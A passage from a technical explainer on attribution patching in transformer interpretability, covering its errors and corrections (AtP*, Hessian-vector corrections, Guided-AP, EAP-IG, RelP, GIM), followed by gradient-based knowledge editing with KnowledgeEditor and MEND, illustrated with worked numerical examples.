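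One would expect such a result from accurate estimates, but the estimates were not accurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues also patched the connections for real and fitted a line:

true effect = 0.531 × estimate − 0.049

The fit had an R² of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in true effects. A connection with an estimate of 2 would have a true effect of about 1 on average, with wide scatter.

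The largest estimates from attribution patching tended to be too large, as one would expect when picking the highest values from a noisy list. Syed and colleagues instead take the slope to mean that the method makes effects look about twice as important as they are. But in an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the true effects must have varied about as widely as the estimates (0.531 / 0.52 ≈ 1.02), and the estimates were not twice too large across the board. Some of the worst misses were connections that start at the embeddings.

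Attribution patching can still recover a circuit from such rough estimates because it only has to separate a small group of connections with sizeable effects from thousands with almost none. On indirect object identification, the scores of connections outside the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.140 for those inside it. Only six connections outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

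None of these tasks tests factual recall, and the docstring model has no MLP blocks, so its R² is weak evidence of how well the method would estimate an MLP's role in recalling a fact. The benchmark circuits are also imperfect, because a connection that the human researchers missed counts as an error when an algorithm finds it.

Still, the approach works well for finding circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, performs best on average on the MIB benchmark. Other gradient-based versions are competitive.

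### Finding candidates for real patches

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses to check with real patches or more rigorous methods, not as a substitute for activation patching. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs of individual heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for their attention weights. They were poor for whole running vectors and for the first MLP block. A linear approximation works best for small changes. A head's output is usually a small part of what a cell contains, whereas restoring a running vector replaces everything in the cell.

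This is inconvenient for causal tracing, whose best-known result is a map of running vectors. Attribution patching approximates that map badly, but the map is also the easiest part of the trace to compute exactly. The method is more useful for the next step, finding the heads or neurons behind a strong cell in the map. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend gradient estimates for heads and neurons, and ordinary patching for whole layers or windows of layers if the number of runs is manageable.

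Neurons that help recall a fact are a harder case for attribution patching than attention heads. Nanda expected the method to do badly on circuits in which a few MLPs matter a great deal, which is how Meng and colleagues describe factual recall. Kramár and colleagues tested factual recall in Pythia-12B. The clean prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. They treated every MLP neuron at every token as a site and counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the neurons with the largest effects. Across their tests, attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives, which included patching sites in random order and patching them in groups. The factual test used only one pair of prompts, and because the study compared rankings, it does not show how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

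Their procedure computes the gradient estimates first, then runs the actual patches in order of estimated size. For the neurons of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, checking the top 1,000 would take about 1,004 forward passes in total, instead of 30.7 million. This has become common practice. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes attribution patching as a standard tool for broad searches, with direct interventions reserved for a short list. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) treats exact checks of the largest estimates as the baseline that a better method has to beat. Its experiments include factual completion and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

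A researcher can also repeat the search after confirming a component. In the example where the logit difference is the product of A and B, both get an estimate of zero in the corrupted run. If the researcher already suspects B and restores it with an actual patch, the gradient with respect to A becomes 1, and a second backward pass gives A a nonzero estimate. Each restoration changes the run, so it requires new gradients.

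Running the real patch at each shortlisted site removes false positives and takes one forward pass per site. False negatives are more serious, because a site with a large true effect but an estimate near zero is left off the short list and never tested.

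## Where attribution patching goes wrong, and the corrections

Suppose the output is a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a patch moves its input from −4 to 4. The output rises from 0.018 to 0.982, so the true effect is 0.964. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at −4, 0.0177, by the input change of 8 and estimates an effect of 0.141. It misses 85% of the effect because the curve is almost flat at −4 and rises mostly near zero.

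The slope is already increasing at −4, and the second-order term of the Taylor expansion accounts for this. This term is half the second derivative times the square of the change, ½ × 0.01703 × 64 = 0.545, and raises the estimate to 0.686. Adding the third-order term would give 2.03, more than twice the true effect. Around −4, the Taylor series of this function converges only for changes smaller than about 5.1, so further terms don't help with a patch of 8. Splitting the patch into shorter steps works better, as does computing the strongly curved part exactly and using the gradient only for the rest.

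### Saturated attention

At each token, an attention head compares a query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid of its score, shifted by a constant. This sigmoid is nearly flat when the head puts almost all or almost none of its attention on the token, so the gradient is close to zero even if the patch would completely change where the head attends.

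Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B on their Barcelona prompt. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only for what comes after it:

estimate = (patched attention weights − original attention weights) · gradient with respect to the attention weights

Suppose the patch moves the score from −4 to 4, as in the sigmoid example, and the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit of attention weight. The corrected estimate is 3 × 0.964 = 2.89, whereas the ordinary one is 0.42.

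Correcting the queries takes one extra attention computation, combining the queries of one run with the keys of the other. Keys are harder because each key affects the attention of every later token, so the compute for a naive recalculation would grow with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that changing one key's score leaves the ratios between all the other attention weights unchanged. Correcting all queries and keys then takes less compute than two forward passes. The correction covers only the softmax that the query or key feeds into, so the estimate still goes wrong at saturated heads in later layers.

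### Effects that cancel

The other failure Kramár and colleagues describe occurs when a component has opposite effects along different paths. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly, through what it writes to the running vector, and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, because a later layer reacts to it. The true effect is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimate for the neuron falls to 0.01, which is 90% below the true effect.

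The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 20-layer model, blocking the layer that reacts to the neuron gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other 18 passes give 0.01 each. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by 19 rather than 20, because a component's own layer always contributes zero, which gives 0.062. This is six times the original estimate, so the neuron moves up the list of candidates for a real patch, although 0.062 is still not a good estimate of the true effect.

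On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that case too, it happened between indirect paths.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Different paths cancel on different prompts, so averaging over prompts already removes much of the problem. GradDrop's extra backward passes (one per layer, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results) therefore help less.

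### A bound on what the search missed

AtP\* can still miss components, and checking every component with a real patch would use the compute that AtP\* is meant to save. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets of the components that AtP\* didn't rank near the top. For each of these components, they compare the average effect of patching the subsets that include it with the average effect of patching those that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect, and the estimate becomes more precise as they test more subsets.

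A t-test turns these differences into the smallest upper bound θ on the effect of any remaining component that holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components and tried this in two settings. In one, the bound reached the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In the other, where nothing large was missing, the bound kept falling as the number of samples grew.

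The test assumes that the effects of components in a subset roughly add up. If components interact, the estimate for each one is biased by the sum of its interactions times the share of components in a subset. The bound also applies to patching one component at a time, so a component that normally helps recall the fact can have an effect below the bound if it has a backup.

### The second-order term

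For a general treatment of the error, let *a* be the activation that a patch overwrites, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and *M* the output measure. If the patch goes only a fraction *t* of the way, the output is *g*(*t*) = *M*(*a* + *t*δ). The chain rule gives

*g*′(0) = ∇*M* · δ

*g*″(0) = δᵀ*H*δ

where ∇*M* is the gradient at *a* and *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of *M* with respect to the entries of *a*. Expanding *g* around 0 and setting *t* = 1 gives

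true effect = ∇*M* · δ + ½δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, so its error is ½δᵀ*H*δ plus the remainder. The factor of ½ appears because the gradient changes by about *H*δ over the whole path, so on average it differs from its starting value by about half that.

The earlier two-entry example had the gradient (2.0, 0.4) and the patch difference (0.5, −1.0), which gave an estimate of 0.6. Suppose the only curvature comes from a term 2*a*₁*a*₂ in the output, so that the two entries interact. The second-order term is then 2 × 0.5 × (−1.0) = −1.0, and the true effect is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the original estimate has the wrong sign.

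Zhang and Wang use the second-order term both to flag unreliable estimates and to correct them. Their reliability score is the size of the term relative to the original estimate:

reliability score = |½δᵀ*H*δ| / |∇*M* · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. The score is 1.67 in the two-entry example and 3.9 for the sigmoid. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

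The estimate can be corrected by adding ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian of *M* with respect to the activation. For an activation with 1,000 entries, *H* has a million entries, but the correction can be computed without finding them all. A first backward pass gives the gradient ∇*M*. A second differentiates ∇*M* · δ, with δ held fixed, to give the vector *H*δ. Half the dot product of this vector with δ is the correction, which Zhang and Wang call the Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction.

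In GPT-2 small, the correction improved the estimate for an attention head that ranks seventh by true effect on indirect object identification. The head's true effect was 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The corrected estimate of 0.404 moved it up to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

A high reliability score doesn't mean the correction will work. If a patch moves a sigmoid's input from −20 to 20, the true effect is almost exactly 1 and the score is 20, but the corrected estimate is still below 0.000002. A component with a very high score is therefore a candidate for a real patch.

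### Several steps, and their cost

The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's length, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into *K* equal steps and apply the second-order formula to each. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*². For the sigmoid, the estimated effect is 0.686 with one step, 1.207 with two and 0.989 with four, against a true effect of 0.964. Two steps are hardly more accurate than one here because the second step starts at zero, where the curve is steepest.

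The compute required depends on whether components can share the calculation. Zhang and Wang describe a version that uses two backward passes for all components at once. However, each component's share of the combined product then includes its interactions with all the others, and these are not part of the effect of patching it alone. Calculating the isolated term exactly requires a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, which takes more compute than the single forward pass of a real patch. The multi-step form also takes more compute than a real patch, because it needs separate runs with only one component moved. In their exact form, these corrections are therefore more useful for studying why the estimates fail than for saving compute.

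### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the patch rather than to the patched component's own nonlinearity. They patched MLP neurons at the input to the activation function and found that, across three model families, the second derivative of the model's output was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's second derivative left errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

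This comparison leaves out a factor. If *f* is the activation function and *z* its input, the chain rule gives

d²*M*/d*z*² = *M*′ · *f*″(*z*) + *M*″ · *f*′(*z*)²

where *M*′ and *M*″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from the activation function's curvature and the second from curvature downstream. Comparing the total with *f*″(*z*) alone ignores *M*′, which differs from neuron to neuron in both size and sign. The correlation could therefore be low even if the first term dominated.

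Other measurements in the same paper suggest that it often does. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for neurons patched at the input to the activation function but only 6.2% for neurons patched at its output, even though the later layers are the same in both cases. This is a good reason to patch neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

The claim is better founded for attention heads, because a head's output passes only through a linear projection before it is added to the running vector. All the curvature must therefore come from later computation.

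### Errors by task

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates for attention heads with the effects of real patches in three kinds of task. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For comparison, the table includes integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path of the patch.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
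|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name identification** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| **Greater-than** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
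| Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| **Factual recall** | | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

On name identification (the indirect object task), the corrections work well in every model except Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduce the error from 19.78% to 3.54%. On factual recall, the same model's error falls from 53.19% to 48.69%. No correction in the table brings any model's error on factual recall below 31%.

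Zhang and Wang also report that a single step reduces the median error over all heads and prompts by 72% to 90%. For the five most important heads on factual prompts, the table shows reductions of only 4% to 17%.

Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary, whereas causal tracing adds noise to the subject. The replaced token may belong to the subject in some prompts and to the words after it in others, so a head with a large effect in this test may have nothing to do with the subject.

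A separate test used 49 pairs that swap the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. One HVP step reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. This is more encouraging, but the average doesn't show how well the correction works on the few heads that matter most.

The remaining errors on factual prompts are puzzlingly large, because with enough steps, integrated gradients for a single head must give the exact effect of patching it. The five-step correction and integrated gradients agree to within half a percentage point in all three models where both ran on factual prompts, but both remain 32% to 64% away from the real patches. On name identification in Pythia-410M, increasing integrated gradients from 10 to 35 steps did not reduce the error (17.26% and 18.47%). Sharp bends between steps could explain these results, but so could a mismatch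 between what the estimates and the reference patches compute. The table is therefore good evidence that these corrections did little for factual recall, but weaker evidence that curvature caused the remaining error.

Errors of this size also affect which heads attribution patching ranks highest. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included on average only 46% of the true top five. On name identification, they included 78%.

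### Integrated gradients

For the sigmoid, the slopes at −4, −2, 0 and 2 average 0.119. Multiplying by the change of 8 gives 0.955, close to the true effect of 0.964. Integrated gradients are accurate here because they include the steep part of the curve, which the slope at the starting point misses.

A variant that needs less compute takes a single gradient halfway between the original and patched activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this cancels the second-order error, leaving only terms of third order and above. The estimate works for small patches but can fail badly for large ones. For example, if a sigmoid's input is patched from −4 to 4, the slope at the midpoint is 0.25, so the estimated change in output is 2.0, while the true change is about 0.96.

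Applying integrated gradients to each head separately takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head directly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt and give exact results.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov avoid this cost in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Instead of moving one component at a time, it blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. The same few runs serve every connection. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the version for single components:

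estimate = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient over the blended runs

Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the output measure, because its gradient is not zero on the blended inputs. *Beyond Patching* points out that researchers often use the same divergence to judge the finished circuit, so the search then directly targets the measure used in evaluation.

However, EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component in an otherwise unchanged run. Suppose blending raises A and B together from 0 to 1 in the earlier example, where the logit difference is their product. The gradient with respect to A is B, which averages ½ over the blend, so A and B each get half of the total effect. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but patching A alone changes the logit difference by 0 if both start at 0, and by 1 if both start at 1.

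Shared credit can be an advantage when finding circuits, because a circuit needs both A and B. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to choose where to edit a model's knowledge, adopted EAP-IG because plain gradients can miss a neuron that is fully active and therefore in a flat region. Zhang and Wang's tests on MIB, the circuit-finding benchmark, support this choice. On name identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B, circuits found with EAP-IG scored 1.64 for how well they preserve the model's performance, compared with 0.27 for edge attribution patching.

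### Learning the errors from a few real patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and Wang developed with Minxing Zheng, needs no second derivatives. It actually patches a few components and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Guided-AP therefore divides the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patches a small sample from each group. It adds the median error in the sample to every unchecked estimate. For example, if the sampled effects were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 above their estimates, it would raise all the unchecked estimates by 0.02. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

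With 256 real patches per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 26% on factual prompts, compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates. The reduction was 12% in Qwen3-14B and 17.5% in Qwen3-32B. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B, so Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates for the other neurons.

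The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on name identification in Gemma-2-9B.

Guided-AP can also reuse corrections from earlier calibration prompts, because a component's error is often similar across prompts of one task. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect by 0.1 on average in the calibration prompts, Guided-AP adds 0.1 to that head's average estimate on new prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any real patches on the new prompts and with corrections to only 13% to 18% of the heads.

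This is a much better result for factual recall than the HVP corrections achieved, but it concerns a head's average effect over many prompts, and the error on an individual fact may vary around that average. Zhang and colleagues also used the learned errors to choose which 16 heads to actually patch on individual factual prompts. For the same total compute, this gave 18% to 20% more error than patching as many of the heads with the largest estimated effects as possible.

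A learned correction reduces a head's average error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On name identification in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrections increased the error of the averages by 52%. For calibration, Zhang and colleagues measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so some heads contributed data only from prompts where their estimates were unusually large. This may explain the increase. Even where the corrections helped, an analysis had to cover about 500 to 2,700 prompts before they saved more compute than the calibration patches used.

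### Changing the backward pass

RelP and GIM change how the gradient passes through the network, and both take about as much compute as attribution patching. RelP is designed to predict the effect of patching one component alone, while GIM is designed to capture what happens when several interacting components change together.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. On the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights and the scaling factors of normalisation layers as constants. For activation functions, it replaces the local slope with the ratio of output to input. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Large, its estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of real patches, compared with 0.006 for attribution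 patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test RelP on factual recall. RelP also ignores any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend, because it holds attention weights constant. Queries and keys act only through those weights, so RelP's estimates for them would be exactly zero.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) for cases where components can stand in for one another. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that both supply the value 1, and ignores a third that supplies 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves the attention to the other token and leaves the output at 1. The gradient with respect to each score is zero, even though suppressing the first two together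 reduces the output to 0.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature on the backward pass, which spreads the attention more evenly. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08. Both scores now count as important, even though actually patching either one alone would still have no effect. This is the right result if the aim is to predict the effect of suppressing them together.

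GIM also holds the normalisation factors constant and halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Edin and colleagues illustrate the halving with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, which gives a product of (4 × 3) × (5 × 3) = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so halving makes it exact. Whether halving helps depends on the replacement value. If a patch changes the input from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, and the halved estimate of 60 is less accurate than the ordinary estimate of 120.

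Edin and colleagues report that GIM gets the best results on MIB's circuit-finding track. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM with real patches of single heads, it did worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. One of these was factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, where GIM's error was 71.35%, compared with 53.19% for attribution patching. GIM did better in their smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, which averaged over heads more broadly, with an error of 2.6% compared with 4.4%. There is therefore little reason to prefer GIM for shortlisting individual heads to check with real patches, but it may be better for finding a set of components that work together.

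## MEND: turning a gradient into a weight edit

Attribution patching differentiates with respect to activations, but a lasting correction has to change the weights. Fine-tuning changes them by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. However, one corrected answer contains very little information about which other answers should change with it.

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, measured two ways that fine-tuning on a single fact can go wrong. They fine-tuned all layers of a BART-base question-answering model, which has 139 million parameters, on one new answer at a time. The model always learned the answer, but it kept only 67.6% of its predictions on other questions. They also fine-tuned only the first layer of a BERT-base model that they had trained to judge whether claims are true. This model kept 99.4% of its other judgements,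 but the new judgement carried over to only 42.2% of rephrased claims.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame much of fine-tuning's poor record on the usual procedure, which trains on each edit until it succeeds before moving on to the next. They got much better results by going through all the edits repeatedly in small batches, though this doesn't help someone who has only one correction to make.

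Another option is to train a second network on many practice edits so that it learns how to adjust the gradient. A network that outputs a change to another network's weights is called a hypernetwork. One that took in the whole gradient and returned the whole update would be far too large. A *d* × *d* weight matrix has a gradient with *d*² entries, so even a single linear layer from gradient to update would need *d*⁴ parameters. Restricting the update to the product of a column vector and a row vector would reduce the layer's outputs to 2*d*, but Mitchell and colleagues calculate that it would still need 2*d*³ parameters. With *d* = 10,000, that is two trillion parameters to edit a matrix with 100 million entries.

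### KnowledgeEditor

De Cao and colleagues' own hypernetwork, KnowledgeEditor, avoids this problem by reading the text of the edit instead of the gradient. An LSTM (a recurrent network that processes text token by token) takes in the question, the model's current answer and the new answer. Small networks then use its summary to produce a mask and an offset for each weight matrix:

weight change = gate × (mask ⊙ gradient + offset)

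The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the gate is a number between 0 and 1. To save parameters, the mask and the offset are each the product of a column vector and a row vector. The editor still had 54 million parameters for BERT-base, which itself has 110 million, and 67 million for BART-base.

During training, the editor learns to make the new answer likely while keeping the edited model's output probabilities on other inputs close to the original ones. De Cao and colleagues set a limit on the KL divergence between the original and edited probabilities, and lowered that limit by a fifth whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of edits. When they limited the size of the weight change instead, the question-answering model kept only 46.7% of its other predictions, because even a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the outputs.

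The results for question answering, in percent, were:

| Method | New answer given | Carries over to rephrasings | Other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 97.8 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, all layers | 80.7 | 76.4 | 95.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7 | 86.5 | 98.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rephrasings | 94.1 | 91.2 | 98.6 |

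KnowledgeEditor made a single update per edit, whereas fine-tuning could take up to 100 steps. When De Cao and colleagues let the editor repeat its update until the answer changed, its success rate rose above 99%.

The gradient was important for training. Without it, the editor took about ten times as long to train for fact-checking and never reached an acceptable level on question answering. But the updates it learned to make were nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with an average cosine similarity of −0.018 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.451 for fine-tuning. De Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean little, since even related directions can have a similarity close to zero in a space with so many dimensions.

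### The gradient for one token

MEND takes the gradient itself as input, and can afford to because the gradient of a weight matrix *W* for one token is just δ*u*ᵀ, the outer product of the output error δ and the input *u*. To derive this, write the output *z* = *Wu* entry by entry:

*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ

The weight *W*ᵢⱼ affects only the output entry *z*ᵢ, at a rate of *u*ⱼ. If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to *z*ᵢ, the chain rule gives

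∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = δᵢ *u*ⱼ

For example, an error of (3, −1) and an input of (1, 2) give a matrix with the rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Every row is a multiple of the input, so the matrix has rank one. With *d* = 10,000, the gradient has 100 million entries, but 20,000 numbers determine all of them. An editor that takes *u* and δ gets the complete gradient from 2*d* numbers instead of *d*².

The gradient for a whole prompt is the sum of its tokens' outer products, and *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rank of this sum is at most the number of tokens. MEND processes each token's pair of vectors separately, then adds the results.

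Katz and colleagues also describe how a fine-tuning step changes the two matrices of an MLP block. In the first matrix, it adds copies of the block's inputs to the neurons' weights or subtracts them, so that the neurons respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. In the second, it shifts the block's output towards the embedding of the new answer.

### A worked example

In the two-neuron model, an edit affected other prompts in proportion to the dot product of their activations with those of the edited prompt. The same holds for a full matrix. A plain gradient step with step size η changes *W* to *W* − ηδ*u*ᵀ, so the output for another input *x* changes by

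−ηδ (*u* · *x*)

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The edit prompt gives the input *u* = (1, 2), and an unrelated prompt gives *x* = (2, 1). The error is −1, so the output should rise, and the step size is 0.1. The plain gradient step adds (0.1, 0.2) to the weights, which raises the output by 0.5 for the edit prompt and by 0.4 for the unrelated one, in proportion to *u* · *u* = 5 and *u* · *x* = 4. A smaller step would not help, because it would reduce both effects by the same factor.

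An editor can replace *u* in the update with a different vector:

| Vector used in the update | Dot product with *u* | Dot product with *x* |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (−1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| (−5/3, 10/3) | 5 | 0 |

With (−1, 2), the edit no longer affects the unrelated prompt, but its effect on the edited prompt falls from 5 to 3. Multiplying the vector by 5/3 restores the full effect.

But the new vector also makes the weight change two thirds larger, and it may disturb the model's outputs on other inputs more. For a third prompt with the input (1, 0), the dot product goes from 1 to −5/3, so the edit has a larger effect in the opposite direction. The edit may also work less well on rephrasings. If a rephrasing of the edited prompt gives the input (1.5, 1.5), halfway between *u* and *x*, the dot product falls from 4.5 to 2.5.

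The best replacement therefore depends on which directions unrelated prompts tend to use and which ones rephrasings share with the edited prompt. MEND never receives *x* when it makes an edit, so it has to learn these regularities from its practice edits.

### The editor network

For each token, MEND joins *u* and δ into one vector *z* of length 2*d* and passes it through two blocks:

*h* = *z* + ReLU(*s*₁ ⊙ (*U*₁*V*₁*z* + *b*) + *o*₁)

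output = *h* + ReLU(*s*₂ ⊙ (*U*₂*V*₂*h*) + *o*₂)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output has the same length as *z*, and MEND splits it into a new input vector *ũ* and a new error vector δ̃, which Mitchell and colleagues call the pseudoactivation and the pseudodelta. The outer product of these two vectors replaces the token's original gradient.

The matrices *U* and *V* keep the editor small. A full matrix from *z* to an output of the same length would have 4*d*² entries, or 400 million with *d* = 10,000. If *V* first reduces *z* to 100 numbers (an illustrative choice) and *U* expands them back to full length, the matrices in the two blocks together have about 8 million entries.

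At the start of training, *U*₁ and *U*₂ contain only zeros, so both blocks return their input unchanged. MEND therefore begins with approximately the fine-tuning gradient and learns to improve on it. *V*₁ and *V*₂ start with random values because, if they were also zero, neither *U* nor *V* would receive a gradient and both would stay at zero.

The starting point is only approximately the gradient because MEND first normalises the inputs. The entries of *u* and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, which slows training, so MEND subtracts from each entry its average over the training edits and divides by its standard deviation. In the formula above, each block can only raise the entries it receives, because ReLU never returns a negative number. The normalisation would therefore have to lower the first entry to turn (1, 2) into (−1, 2), as in the worked example.

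MEND uses one editor for all matrices of the same shape. The two matrices of an MLP block have different shapes, so two editors are enough for any number of layers. Each layer has its own vectors *s* and *o*, which scale and shift the intermediate results so that the shared editor can treat layers differently. Each layer also has its own step size α, which MEND learns during training.

Once the editor is trained, an edit takes four steps:

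1. Run the model on the prompt and save the input *u* to every editable matrix at every token.
2. Compute the loss for the desired answer and run a backward pass to get the matching errors δ.
3. Pass each pair through the editor to get *ũ* and δ̃.
4. For each matrix, add up the outer products δ̃*ũ*ᵀ over the tokens, multiply the sum by α and subtract it from the weights.

The edited model has the same size and architecture as before and runs without the editor. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts MEND's design to models that process images as well as text.

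KnowledgeEditor adjusts the gradient less flexibly than MEND. Entry (*i*, *j*) of its mask is a product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, so applying the mask multiplies each entry of δ and each entry of *u* by its own factor. These factors are the same for every token, whereas MEND can treat each token differently and can let one entry of *u* or δ influence another.

### Training on practice edits

Each practice edit consists of a prompt with a new answer, a rephrasing of the prompt, and a randomly chosen unrelated input. MEND makes the edit using the original prompt, and two losses then measure the result:

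- The **edit loss** is the negative log-probability that the edited model assigns to the new answer on the rephrased prompt.
- The **locality loss** is the KL divergence between the original and the edited model's predictions on the unrelated input.

The total loss is the locality loss plus 0.1 times the edit loss. MEND differentiates this total with respect to the editor's parameters and updates them. It then discards the edit, so the next practice edit starts from the original model.

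The model's own weights never change while the editor is being trained. The vectors *u* and δ come from the unedited model, so the training treats them as constants, and MEND never has to differentiate a gradient. Editable Neural Networks (ENN), which Sinitsin and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead retrains the model itself so that a later gradient step will produce a good edit. This requires second derivatives and an additional copy of the original model, and it can also change the model's answers before anyone has made an edit. Mitchell and colleagues did not have enough memory to run ENN on their largest models, but they trained MEND on a single GPU in less than a day, even for a model with more than ten billion parameters.

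The new answers in the practice edits only have to be plausible. One gives Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace as Addis Ababa, although she was born in Berkeley. False answers are as useful as true ones for teaching the editor how to change a person's birthplace in general.

### The user chooses the layers

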